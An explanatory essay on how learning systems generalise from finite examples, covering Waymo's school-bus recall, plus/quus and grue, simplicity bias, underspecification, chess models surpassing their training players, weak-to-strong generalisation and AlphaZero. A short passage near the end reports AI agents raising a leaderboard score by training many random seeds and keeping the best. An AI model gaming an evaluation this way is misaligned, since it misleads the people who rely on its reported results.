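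A model that only copies human drivers treats every difference from the driver as a similar kind of error, though ten centimetres matter far more beside a cyclist than on an empty road. Penalties can mark some errors as more serious, which recordings of human driving don't do. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo researchers and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using simple penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. They trained the model on more than 100,000 miles of city driving. In the most difficult test situations, it failed over 38 percent less often than a model trained only to imitate.

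Developers also have to choose which drivers their models copy. Cameras on the school buses in Austin, Texas, record more than 7,000 illegal passes a year, mostly by human drivers. A model that faithfully copied the city's traffic would learn to pass stopped school buses too.

### Learned planners and safety checks

The newest systems use learned models for most of the steps from sensing to steering. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (December 2025), Waymo describes a fast model that combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A slower model, trained from Google's Gemini, helps with rare scenes that require general knowledge. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the car may need to turn back even if the lane beside the fire is open. Another component uses both models' outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose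 a path.

Waymo trains these parts together but also has them produce explicit descriptions of objects and the road layout, which other software can use to check a proposed path before the car follows it. Nvidia, which sells computers and software to carmakers, announced a related design in January 2026. It runs a large learned model alongside a more conventional planner, and a separate program decides whether the learned model's plan is safe enough to use.

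Tesla has gone further in replacing hand-written code. In early 2024, it announced in the release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving that a single neural network, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced over 300,000 lines of code for city streets. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, defended this approach in 2025 with the example of a large puddle, which a car can drive through or avoid by entering the oncoming lane. It would be very hard to write rules that weigh driving through the puddle against spending a few seconds in the wrong lane for every road and every view ahead. Human drivers make this choice all the time, so a model can learn it from recordings of their driving.

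The example is a good argument against writing all the costs by hand. It is a weaker argument against separate checks, because a check only has to reject a path that would lead to a head-on collision, not choose between the puddle and the other lane.

Separate checks catch only what their designers specified. A program that checks following distances will stop a car from driving too close to a bus, but it won't stop the car from slowly passing a stopped school bus on an empty stretch of road, because there is nothing for the car to hit.

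### The school-bus recall

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that were letting children on or off. The law here is clear and well known. When a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, drivers must stop and stay stopped, because children may be about to cross.

Waymo explained the fault to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which published the explanation as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had features to keep Waymo's cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then move off to clear the way, even though the school bus's lights were still flashing.

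These features had been in the software for some time, but the problem appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and the new predictions led it to misclassify the car as being in the way. The two priorities then conflicted, even though the engineers had changed neither. Reading through the list of rules before the release probably wouldn't have revealed the fault, and testing the new predictions on their own might not have either.

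The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating an increase in such events, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

The remedy was a software update that no longer ranks moving out of another vehicle's way above staying still for a school bus with its signals on. NHTSA's document does not explain whether engineers wrote the earlier ranking by hand or the software learned it in training, but a rulebook could state the new ranking in one line.

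### Violations after the update

The update did not end the violations. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin school district's lawyer complained on 20 November of five violations since 5 November, when Waymo had told the district that its updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not have had the new software yet, since Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November.

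This can't explain the 1 December incident. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* reports that, according to the district's police chief, a Waymo car passed a bus while students were boarding and after the bus's red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed its updated cars did better than human drivers in these situations.

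In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses of different makes for four hours of tests. Ekbatani reports that two or three more violations followed, bringing the total to 24 by mid-January. Human drivers commit thousands of violations in Austin each year, but they far outnumber Waymo's cars. The totals can't show which group is more careful unless we also know how often each one meets a stopped school bus.

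A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different cause from the one in the recall. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus from the opposite direction at about 7:55 a.m. and was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who helps the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

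Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them right behind the Waymo car. Nobody was hurt. The ranking of the rules made no difference, because the car acted on a wrong answer about whether the bus had its signals on. Asking a person is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it makes the car's behaviour depend on how attentive that person is and how well they can see the scene. The car had already stopped correctly, and would have done better to stay stopped until the stop arms went in.

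On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's 2025 software update was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents known to the agency happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Only a minority of Austin's 24 violations happened after that point, so the agency is probably also counting later incidents or incidents elsewhere. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential.

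Most of the incidents could have happened after the update without the cars getting worse, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period since then has been much longer. Waymo says that its cars have received no citations since March 2026, which is compatible with the agency's statement if most of the later incidents happened during the winter. But even then, the November 2025 update can't have been enough, and later changes must have contributed to the improvement.

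Neither investigation has found what caused the later violations. NHTSA's inquiry could lead to another recall. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January 2026 that the safety board's investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would put its conclusions in early 2027.

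## Why does a learner extend finite examples one way rather than another?

Recordings of good drivers determine what a learner should do only in the situations they contain. In a small enough problem, one can count the possibilities they leave open. Suppose a machine must again advise a driver to go or wait at a turn, but now from three yes-or-no facts: whether the gap in the traffic is long, whether the crossing is clear of pedestrians, and whether it is daytime. These facts make eight possible situations, and the advice in each can be "go" or "wait", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions from situations to advice.

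The machine watches a careful driver in six of the eight situations. By day, she goes only when the gap is long and the crossing is clear. At night, the machine sees her only when the gap is short, and she waits. Four functions fit everything she did.

| Function | Night, long gap, clear crossing | Night, long gap, pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Do the same as by day | go | wait |
| Never turn at night | wait | wait |
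| Ignore pedestrians at night | go | go |
| At night, go only if the gap is long and someone is crossing | wait | go |

Most people would pick the first function, and a nervous driver might pick the second. Nobody would pick the last, but it fits the examples just as well. The number of candidates grows very quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 possible situations, and after a learner has seen 1,000 of them, 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) functions still fit.

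### No free lunch

If the four functions are equally likely, any learner's advice about an unseen situation has an even chance of being right, because two of the functions give "go" and two give "wait". The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, extend this to problems of any size. In the version given by *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), no algorithm outperforms any other on a uniform average over all possible problems of a particular type. To do well on unseen cases, a learner must therefore have an inductive bias that suits the problems it meets.

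The uniform average is strange, however, because almost all possible functions have no pattern. The usual measure of pattern is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that outputs the data. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one in 1,000 strings of a given length can be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. An average over all functions is therefore mostly an average over functions whose outputs look like coin tosses, which nobody expects to learn. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems occur. If structured problems are more common than the uniform average assumes, some learners are better than others.

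*Limits for learning with Language Models* (Asher, Bhar and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models can't learn the full meaning of "every", which applies to collections of any size, but its proof needs similar caution. One version assumes that the model starts with no preference among hypotheses about longer lists, so short lists teach it nothing about long ones. This comes close to assuming that the model has no useful inductive bias. Another version relies on texts becoming less probable as they get longer, but it isn't obvious why this should stop a model from judging a long list correctly.

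### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke found a much more unsettling version of the problem in Wittgenstein. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, restate his example and use it to design tests for language models. Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic replies that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant *quus*:

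$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum the person has ever done has the same answer under plus and quus. The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 = 125, but asks what fact about the person shows that they meant addition by "plus" all along.

Defining adding as counting two heaps together doesn't answer the sceptic, who can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. Saying that the person was always disposed to answer 125 is more promising, but it has two problems. Someone who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give wrong answers, and the disposition doesn't make them right. Also, sums of numbers too long to read in a lifetime have correct answers, though nobody is disposed to give them.

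The puzzle combines two questions that are easier to handle separately: which function a system computes, and what makes an answer correct. For example, an adder that stores its results in eight binary digits can't hold a number above 255, so it starts again from 0 and gives 200 + 100 as 44. Engineers can discover this by trying all 65,536 pairs of inputs or by reading the circuit diagram, but neither method shows whether 44 is a mistake. It is a mistake in a shop's till, but it may be the intended result in a checksum, a number that computers use to detect damaged data.

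Even finding out which function a large neural network computes is hard, because nobody can try all the inputs and the parameters are much harder to read than a circuit diagram. Tests can rule out many functions, including quus if somebody thinks to try a number above 56.

In his "sceptical solution", Kripke concedes that no fact about a person alone settles whether they mean plus or quus. Other people accept that someone means plus if the person's answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct anyone who says 5. An answer is correct because it survives this practice of correction. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied in 1984 that communities have the same problem as individuals. A whole community has also done only a finite number of sums, so the sceptic can ask whether everyone has meant quus all along. Kripke could answer that he was describing when people are entitled to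 say that someone means plus, not proposing a new fact that settles what the person means. But his account makes it hard to explain how a whole community could get a sum wrong.

Engineers can usually ignore this dispute, because they know that they want plus and can check answers against it. They still have to get a learner to compute plus from a finite number of examples. Barman and colleagues also point out that other people keep correcting a speaker, while a model is tested on a benchmark, which only records past judgements about a fixed set of cases.

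### Where a neural network's bias comes from

A network's architecture, the arrangement of its calculations, makes some functions easier to learn than others. Barman and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to add numbers of up to 20 digits. It got 76 percent of such sums right but none with numbers of 21 to 24 digits. They then added Abacus, a scaffold that labels each digit with its column so that units line up with units and tens with tens. Accuracy rose to 92 percent within the training range, 73 percent at 21 or 22 digits, and 34 percent at 23 or 24. The labels contain no instructions for carrying, but they seem to help by making a new column look more like those in the training examples.

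The training method adds its own bias. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. Its only example has inputs 1 and 2 and the answer 5, so many pairs of weights fit perfectly.

| Weights | Answer for inputs 1 and 2 | Sum of squared weights | Answer for inputs 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 and 2.5 | 5 | 6.25 | 0 |
| 5 and 0 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Here the second weight always changes twice as much as the first, so training that starts from zero arrives at 1 and 2, which has the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs that fit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that this result holds for linear models in general, even though nobody designed gradient descent to select the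 smallest weights. The starting point also matters, because weights that start at 5 and 0 already fit and do not change. Deep networks are not linear, so the result is only a guide to how they behave.

The breadth of the training data also matters, often more than the amount. A million more daytime recordings would rule out none of the four driving functions, but a single recording of the driver waiting for a pedestrian at night, with a long gap in the traffic, would rule out two. This is probably one reason language models handle so many unusual requests, since text from millions of people leaves fewer entirely new cases.

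### Simplicity and grue

Plus seems a better guess than quus because it is simpler, and we can measure simplicity by description length. In Python, plus is `x + y`, which takes 5 characters with spaces, and quus is `x + y if x < 57 and y < 57 else 5`, which takes 33. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed that a program's probability should fall exponentially with its length. If the probability halves with every extra bit and a character takes 8 bits, the 28 extra characters in quus make plus about 10⁶⁷ times more likely. Past sums don't change these odds because both programs predict them correctly.

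This would make plus very probable, but it would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who asks what would make either guess true. Another problem is that the odds depend on Python having a symbol for plus but not for quus. In a language with a built-in symbol for quus, the program for quus would be shorter than the one for plus.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised the same difficulty in the mid-twentieth century with an invented colour word. Say that a thing is *grue* if somebody examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But someone who expects all emeralds to be grue will expect those first examined in 2030 to be blue rather than green.

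"Grue" seems contrived to us because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman pointed out that this depends on which words we start with. He introduced a second word, *bleen*, for things that are blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. People who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would find "green" contrived, because they would have to define it as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen". Goodman thought that people should prefer "green" because it has a long record of use in successful predictions. That is sensible advice, but it relies on the word's history rather than its simplicity.

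Computer scientists face the same problem when they choose a language for measuring description length. A program that translates between two languages has a fixed length, so changing the language can alter a description's length by only a limited amount. This hardly matters with unlimited data, but *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) acknowledges that with finite data, someone could choose a language to suit any measure of simplicity.

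Counting parameters is no more reliable. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curve sin(αx), which has only one adjustable number, α, but can fit any pattern of yes-or-no labels on a suitable set of points, however large the set. For a neural network, the architecture and the way its parameters describe functions serve as the language, so people choose a kind of simplicity when they design the network.

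### Do networks favour simple functions?

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues made this question urgent by training popular networks on a standard set of pictures whose labels they had replaced with random ones. As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, the networks still learned the training labels almost perfectly, though, as expected, they did badly on new pictures. With the true labels, the same networks did well on new pictures, even after the researchers switched off the usual techniques for discouraging complexity. The networks were evidently able to memorise the training labels, so something other than limited capacity must explain why they did well on new pictures.

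One popular explanation is that training tends to find the simplest function that fits the examples. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites evidence that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, typically learn simple interactions between inputs before complicated ones. It also notes that nobody has fully explained this bias. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* connects two kinds of simplicity mathematically, arguing that training for small weights strongly favours functions with short programs.

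Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a trade-off between the bits needed to describe a rule and the bits needed to correct its mistakes. In an invented example, a network can recognise cows by the grass around them or by their shape. If the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves a tenth of a bit per picture, it gives the shorter total description once there are more than 10,000 pictures. On a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor, from simple shortcuts to complex features as the amount of data grew.

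This supports the claim that a simplicity bias exists, but it also shows that the bias can do harm. A network trained on too few pictures of cows will learn to identify them by the grass, because that rule is simpler than one about the cow's shape. If every cow in the pictures stands on grass, more pictures of the same kind won't help, because the shape rule fits them no better than the grass rule.

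Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the popular explanation for a different reason. A theorem in classical learning theory connects simplicity with success on new data, but it concerns the simplicity of the whole class of functions a learner can choose from. A small class can't fit every possible set of labels, so a good fit is unlikely to be luck. The class can be small even if every function in it is complicated. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for single functions, so they think calling a network's choice "simple" makes it sound better justified than it is.

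Several explanations could fill the gap. The world might be simple, but that is a very large assumption to make just to explain how a picture classifier works. People might make their data simple by how they collect and sort it, or the bias might suit some tasks and not others. The last explanation fits the evidence best so far, since the same bias that helps a network find a real pattern can also lead it to rely on the grass.

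### Fifty networks with the same score

If a bias doesn't fully determine what a network learns, accidents of training determine the rest. D'Amour and colleagues, who named this problem underspecification in 2020, illustrate it with a simple model of an epidemic. Early data show only how fast the number of infections grows. This rate is β − 1/*D*, where β is the number of people each patient infects per day at the start and *D* is the number of days a patient stays infectious.

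Suppose the growth rate is 0.3 per day. Then β could be 1.3 and *D* 1, or β could be 0.5 and *D* 5. The two epidemics look the same at first, but about 3 percent of the population is infectious at the peak of one and 23 percent at the peak of the other. A program that fits the early data will produce one forecast or the other depending on where its search starts. Doctors can't tell the two epidemics apart from the early case counts, but they can by finding out how long patients stay infectious.

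D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in real networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed so that each copy started from different parameters. They tested all 50 on ordinary images and on heavily distorted ones.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
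| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy varied about 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary pictures was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on distorted ones. Larger networks trained on much more data did better overall but had the same problem.

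The medical results matter more in practice, because 9 percent accuracy is useless whatever the seed. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease did about equally well on the standard test, but they varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data. Ten copies of a skin-disease model also seemed to vary more on one skin type than chance would explain, though this result is exploratory.

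Language models had hidden differences too. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT and adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 versions matched human ratings about equally well. They then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other jobs. Across versions, the correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer who looked only at the match with human ratings would have had no reason to prefer a version that relied less on gender.

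Later work suggests that the problem is real but varies in severity. John Miller and colleagues reported in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that models with higher scores on ordinary test data usually also do better on new kinds of data, though the relation was weaker for some kinds, such as certain artificial distortions. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Miller's group compared models whose ordinary scores differed widely, while the 50 networks had almost the same score. *PolyPythias* (2025) found that most of 50 training runs of small language models developed in much the same way whatever the seed, with a few outliers. A developer who needs a particular behaviour still has to test for it.

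### Two tests of rules in language models

Language models should be able to avoid some of this uncertainty, because a user can state a rule instead of giving examples. Two studies from 2026 tested how well models apply rules to unfamiliar cases and reached different conclusions.

Barman and colleagues tested whether ten models could find a general rule and keep applying it. In one test, a model had to turn a word problem into a formula and then use the formula on a new problem with the same structure. For example, a woman has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so her income is (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. The new problem was about a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks. Two models from the same family, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, solved about 90 percent of the new problems directly. When they had to use their own formulas, the larger model got 87 percent right and the smaller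 one 72 percent. With much more extreme numbers, these figures fell to 44 and 30 percent.

Another test gave models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers one column at a time. Qwen3-32B got 90 percent of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 percent with 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps, so it often reached the right answer without showing that it had followed the procedure. Barman and colleagues conclude that models haven't really mastered abstraction or the repeated application of a rule.

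The decline with length doesn't by itself show that a model has learned something like quus, because a careful clerk who makes occasional slips will also get fewer long sums right. If a model gets 90 percent of five-digit sums right and is equally likely to slip in every column, it should get about 0.9⁷, or 48 percent, of 35-digit sums right. The observed 39 percent is not far below that. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 percent to zero, while the same calculation predicts 25 percent, so occasional slips alone don't explain its failure.

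The clearest evidence against a general rule comes from models that the researchers themselves trained on addition. Lucie-7B got 99 percent right with numbers of up to 30 digits but only 14 percent with 31 or 32. Occasional slips can't explain such a sudden drop. Barman and colleagues allow that the model may have had trouble representing longer numbers, but it had not learned a procedure that worked regardless of length.

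Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested the claim that language models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. They described the rules of invented languages to GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen, with and without extended reasoning, and gave no examples of correct output. They ran each rule 50 times per model. They searched large collections of training text and found no sign that the models had seen these rules.

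In one experiment, GPT-4o's prompt included a list of letter pairs that are very rare in English. When the prompt asked for an ordinary story, the rare pairs made up 0.2 percent of all letter pairs in a typical run. When it described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, they made up 57 percent. Merely repeating what is in the prompt would not explain this difference, because both prompts contained the list. The base version of Llama, which had no training in following instructions, showed no reliable difference between the two requests.

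Translation was harder. In one task, the ending *-qw* marked the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, so copying the ending would change the meaning. All the models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, though this is a weak test. A second task required answers in numbers and punctuation that shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen with extended reasoning had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero. Qwen occasionally produced an exact translation, which would be very hard using familiar word patterns alone.

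Both groups of researchers agree that performance falls as a task moves further from familiar forms, and that a correct answer isn't enough to tell how a model reached it. They differ over what partial success shows. Zimmerman and colleagues need only some clear cases in which a model used the meaning of an instruction, and they don't count its failures as proof that it failed to represent the rule. Barman and colleagues want the rule to keep working as the numbers grow, so they count a sharp drop in performance as evidence that the model never had the general rule.

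Both conclusions can be true, because a model can use the meaning of an instruction and still apply it unreliably. A few exact translations are strong evidence that language models can do more than copy surface patterns. But 39 percent is a failure for someone who wants a machine to add 35-digit numbers, and it would be better to have the model write a short program and run that.

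## How can a learner outperform its teachers, and when does it only appear to?

A model that learns by copying people, as some self-driving software copies good drivers, can outperform them when something other than their opinion decides what is right. In chess, for example, a move can lose the game even if every teacher recommends it. A model can't outperform its teachers in this way on the meaning of a word, which is more or less whatever people agree it is. In cases like chess, the teachers' mistakes can cancel out in training, or developers can train the model on results instead of on teachers' answers.

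### How mistakes cancel out

Three experts who are each right 70 percent of the time can do better by voting, provided their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. A majority of eleven is right about 92 percent of the time. In general, if *n* is odd and each expert is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

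$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

On yes-or-no questions, voting helps only if *p*, each expert's chance of being right, is above one half. If three experts are each right 40 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right only about 35 percent of the time.

Voting does not correct mistakes that all the experts share. If they all have the same misconception about a fifth of the questions on a test, and each is independently right on 87.5 percent of the rest, each expert still scores 70 percent overall.

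| Number of experts | Majority right, all mistakes independent | Majority right, shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.9% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80.0% |

The second group never gets past 80 percent, however many experts join it. Someone who knew only the experts' individual scores couldn't tell the two groups apart.

A model that learns to predict people's choices can take a vote without anyone organising one. If 40 percent of chess players make the good move in some position and 20 percent make each of three different blunders, a well-trained model will give the four moves those probabilities. Drawing a move at random from them is like asking a randomly chosen player, so it brings no improvement. But the software that draws from a model has a setting called temperature, τ, which changes each probability *p*<sub>i</sub> to

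$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so it makes the good move 40 percent of the time. At 0.25 it does so 84 percent of the time, and close to zero it almost always does. If most players made the same blunder in that position, a low temperature would make the model blunder every time.

### A chess model that beat its examples

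Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this idea by training small language models on written records of real players' games from the website Lichess. They limited each model to games by players up to a certain rating. The models received the moves and results, but no ratings, pictures of the board or rules of chess. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

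The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. This is a large improvement for the first model, since a player rated 1500 should score roughly 95 percent of the points against one rated 1000. Zhang and colleagues use the term transcendence for a model doing better than the best of the experts who produced its data. They proved that a model that reproduces the experts' average behaviour can't achieve transcendence without some change, such as a lower temperature, if every expert is equally likely to have supplied each example.

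Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player often plays reasonably until making one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different positions.

The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated one who makes random slips, but that such slips don't fully explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. In support of this, they found less variety in the stronger group's moves. However, they had only three sets of games to compare, and could measure variety only in positions that came up often, which excludes most of the middle of a game. Their explanation is plausible but not well tested. They claim only that the models removed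 errors, not that they found moves no human expert could have devised.

A learner can also gain from many teachers in ways other than voting. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places and had simulated experts write about it. The world was fictional so that their model could not already know the facts. When 100 experts each had 20 percent of the facts right, the model got over 80 percent right. About 20 experts agreed on each right answer, while the wrong answers were scattered across so many names that hardly any two matched.

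Real misconceptions are seldom so scattered. A model can still do better than each of its teachers if people write mostly about what they know, because most of its training text about law will then come from lawyers. It may also combine facts that no single teacher knew. If one expert knows who employs Ada and another knows where that firm's office is, the model might work out which city Ada works in. Abreu and colleagues point out that this depends on the learner's inductive bias, since a learner biased towards simple solutions will reuse the two facts instead of memorising each combination.

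### Strong students of weak teachers

People may one day have to train models that know more than they do. To study this in advance, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak model in place of the human teacher. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples (with mistakes), and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, and then calculated the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

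$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the correctly trained student 90, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the correctly trained student. A student that only copied its teacher would score 60 and recover none of it.

The students nearly always beat their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers but sometimes more than 40 percent from teachers closer to their own size. The results were worst, at about 10 percent, for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

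Each student had only one teacher, so it wasn't averaging the labels of several. Burns and colleagues argue that the large model had already learned a great deal from its original training text, and that the teacher's labels mainly showed it which task to do. They tested this by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

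The experiment may make the problem look easier than it will be. People who could do these tasks well had written much of GPT-4's training text, but a model with abilities beyond any human's would have no such examples. The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

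Which mistakes a student inherits depends on the student as well as the teacher. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves this for a simple class of learners. For example, a student might only be able to draw straight lines, and learn from a teacher whose points should lie on one. If the teacher's points are too high in some places and too low in others, the student's line will mostly average out the errors. If the errors grow steadily from left to right, the line will tilt and the student will inherit them in full. The less accurate teacher can therefore be the better one to learn from. In one of the paper's examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

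Comparing the teachers with one another doesn't reveal a mistake they share. If one thermometer reads 20 degrees and another reads 22, the true temperature could be 21 or 30, and the thermometers disagree by two degrees either way. To detect a shared mistake, somebody has to supply at least a few correct answers. The proofs don't cover the usual way of training large neural networks, but the point about thermometers applies to any type of learner.

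*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students with weak teachers generally do worse than students trained on correct labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report an exception in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of them spent a week tuning earlier methods on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers and recovered 23 percent of the gap. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, running as agents that could propose ideas and run experiments. The agents recovered 97 percent within five days.

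Part of that improvement may not be real. The agents could submit as many solutions as they liked and see the score each time, and some of them trained many copies from different random seeds and kept the best. If the scores of 100 equally good models vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will be about 2.5 points above the average. But luck can't explain all of the improvement, because the agents' best method also worked on new sets of mathematics and programming problems. Another of their leading methods brought no clear gain when Wen and colleagues tried it on a larger model with Anthropic's production training software.

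### AlphaZero's training loop

The other way to outperform a teacher is to learn without the teacher's examples. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned to play chess well from only the rules, by playing against itself instead of copying human games.

1. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate of the result from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Its parameters start out random, so at first its outputs are useless.
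2. Before each move, the program searches ahead through several hundred continuations. It spends more of them on moves that the network considers likely or that have led to good positions so far.
3. It chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the result.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the search's choices and its estimates get closer to the actual results. Then it plays more games.

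Leaving out a term that keeps the parameters small, the objective for one position is to minimise

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

where *z* is the result of the game, *v* is the network's estimate, π<sub>a</sub> is the share of the search that went to move *a*, and *p*<sub>a</sub> is the network's probability for that move.

In an invented example, the network gives three moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The search tries 800 continuations and uses 560 of them on the second move, because it leads to better positions, 200 on the first and 40 on the third. Training then pushes the network towards those proportions, which are 25, 70 and 5 percent. Next time, the second move will start with a higher probability, and the search can use the time it saves to look deeper. The teacher is the learner with more time to calculate, so it improves whenever the learner does.

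The search also avoids Turing's limit on how much a pupil can learn from rewards alone. A chess game has only one result, but AlphaZero's search works out consequences of the rules to produce a detailed training target for every move.

In its first published match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Critics complained about Stockfish's settings, but in a later match of 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155 and lost only 6. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which ones to examine. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, emphasises that the same design mastered Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Nobody had managed to write good rules of thumb for a Go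 program.

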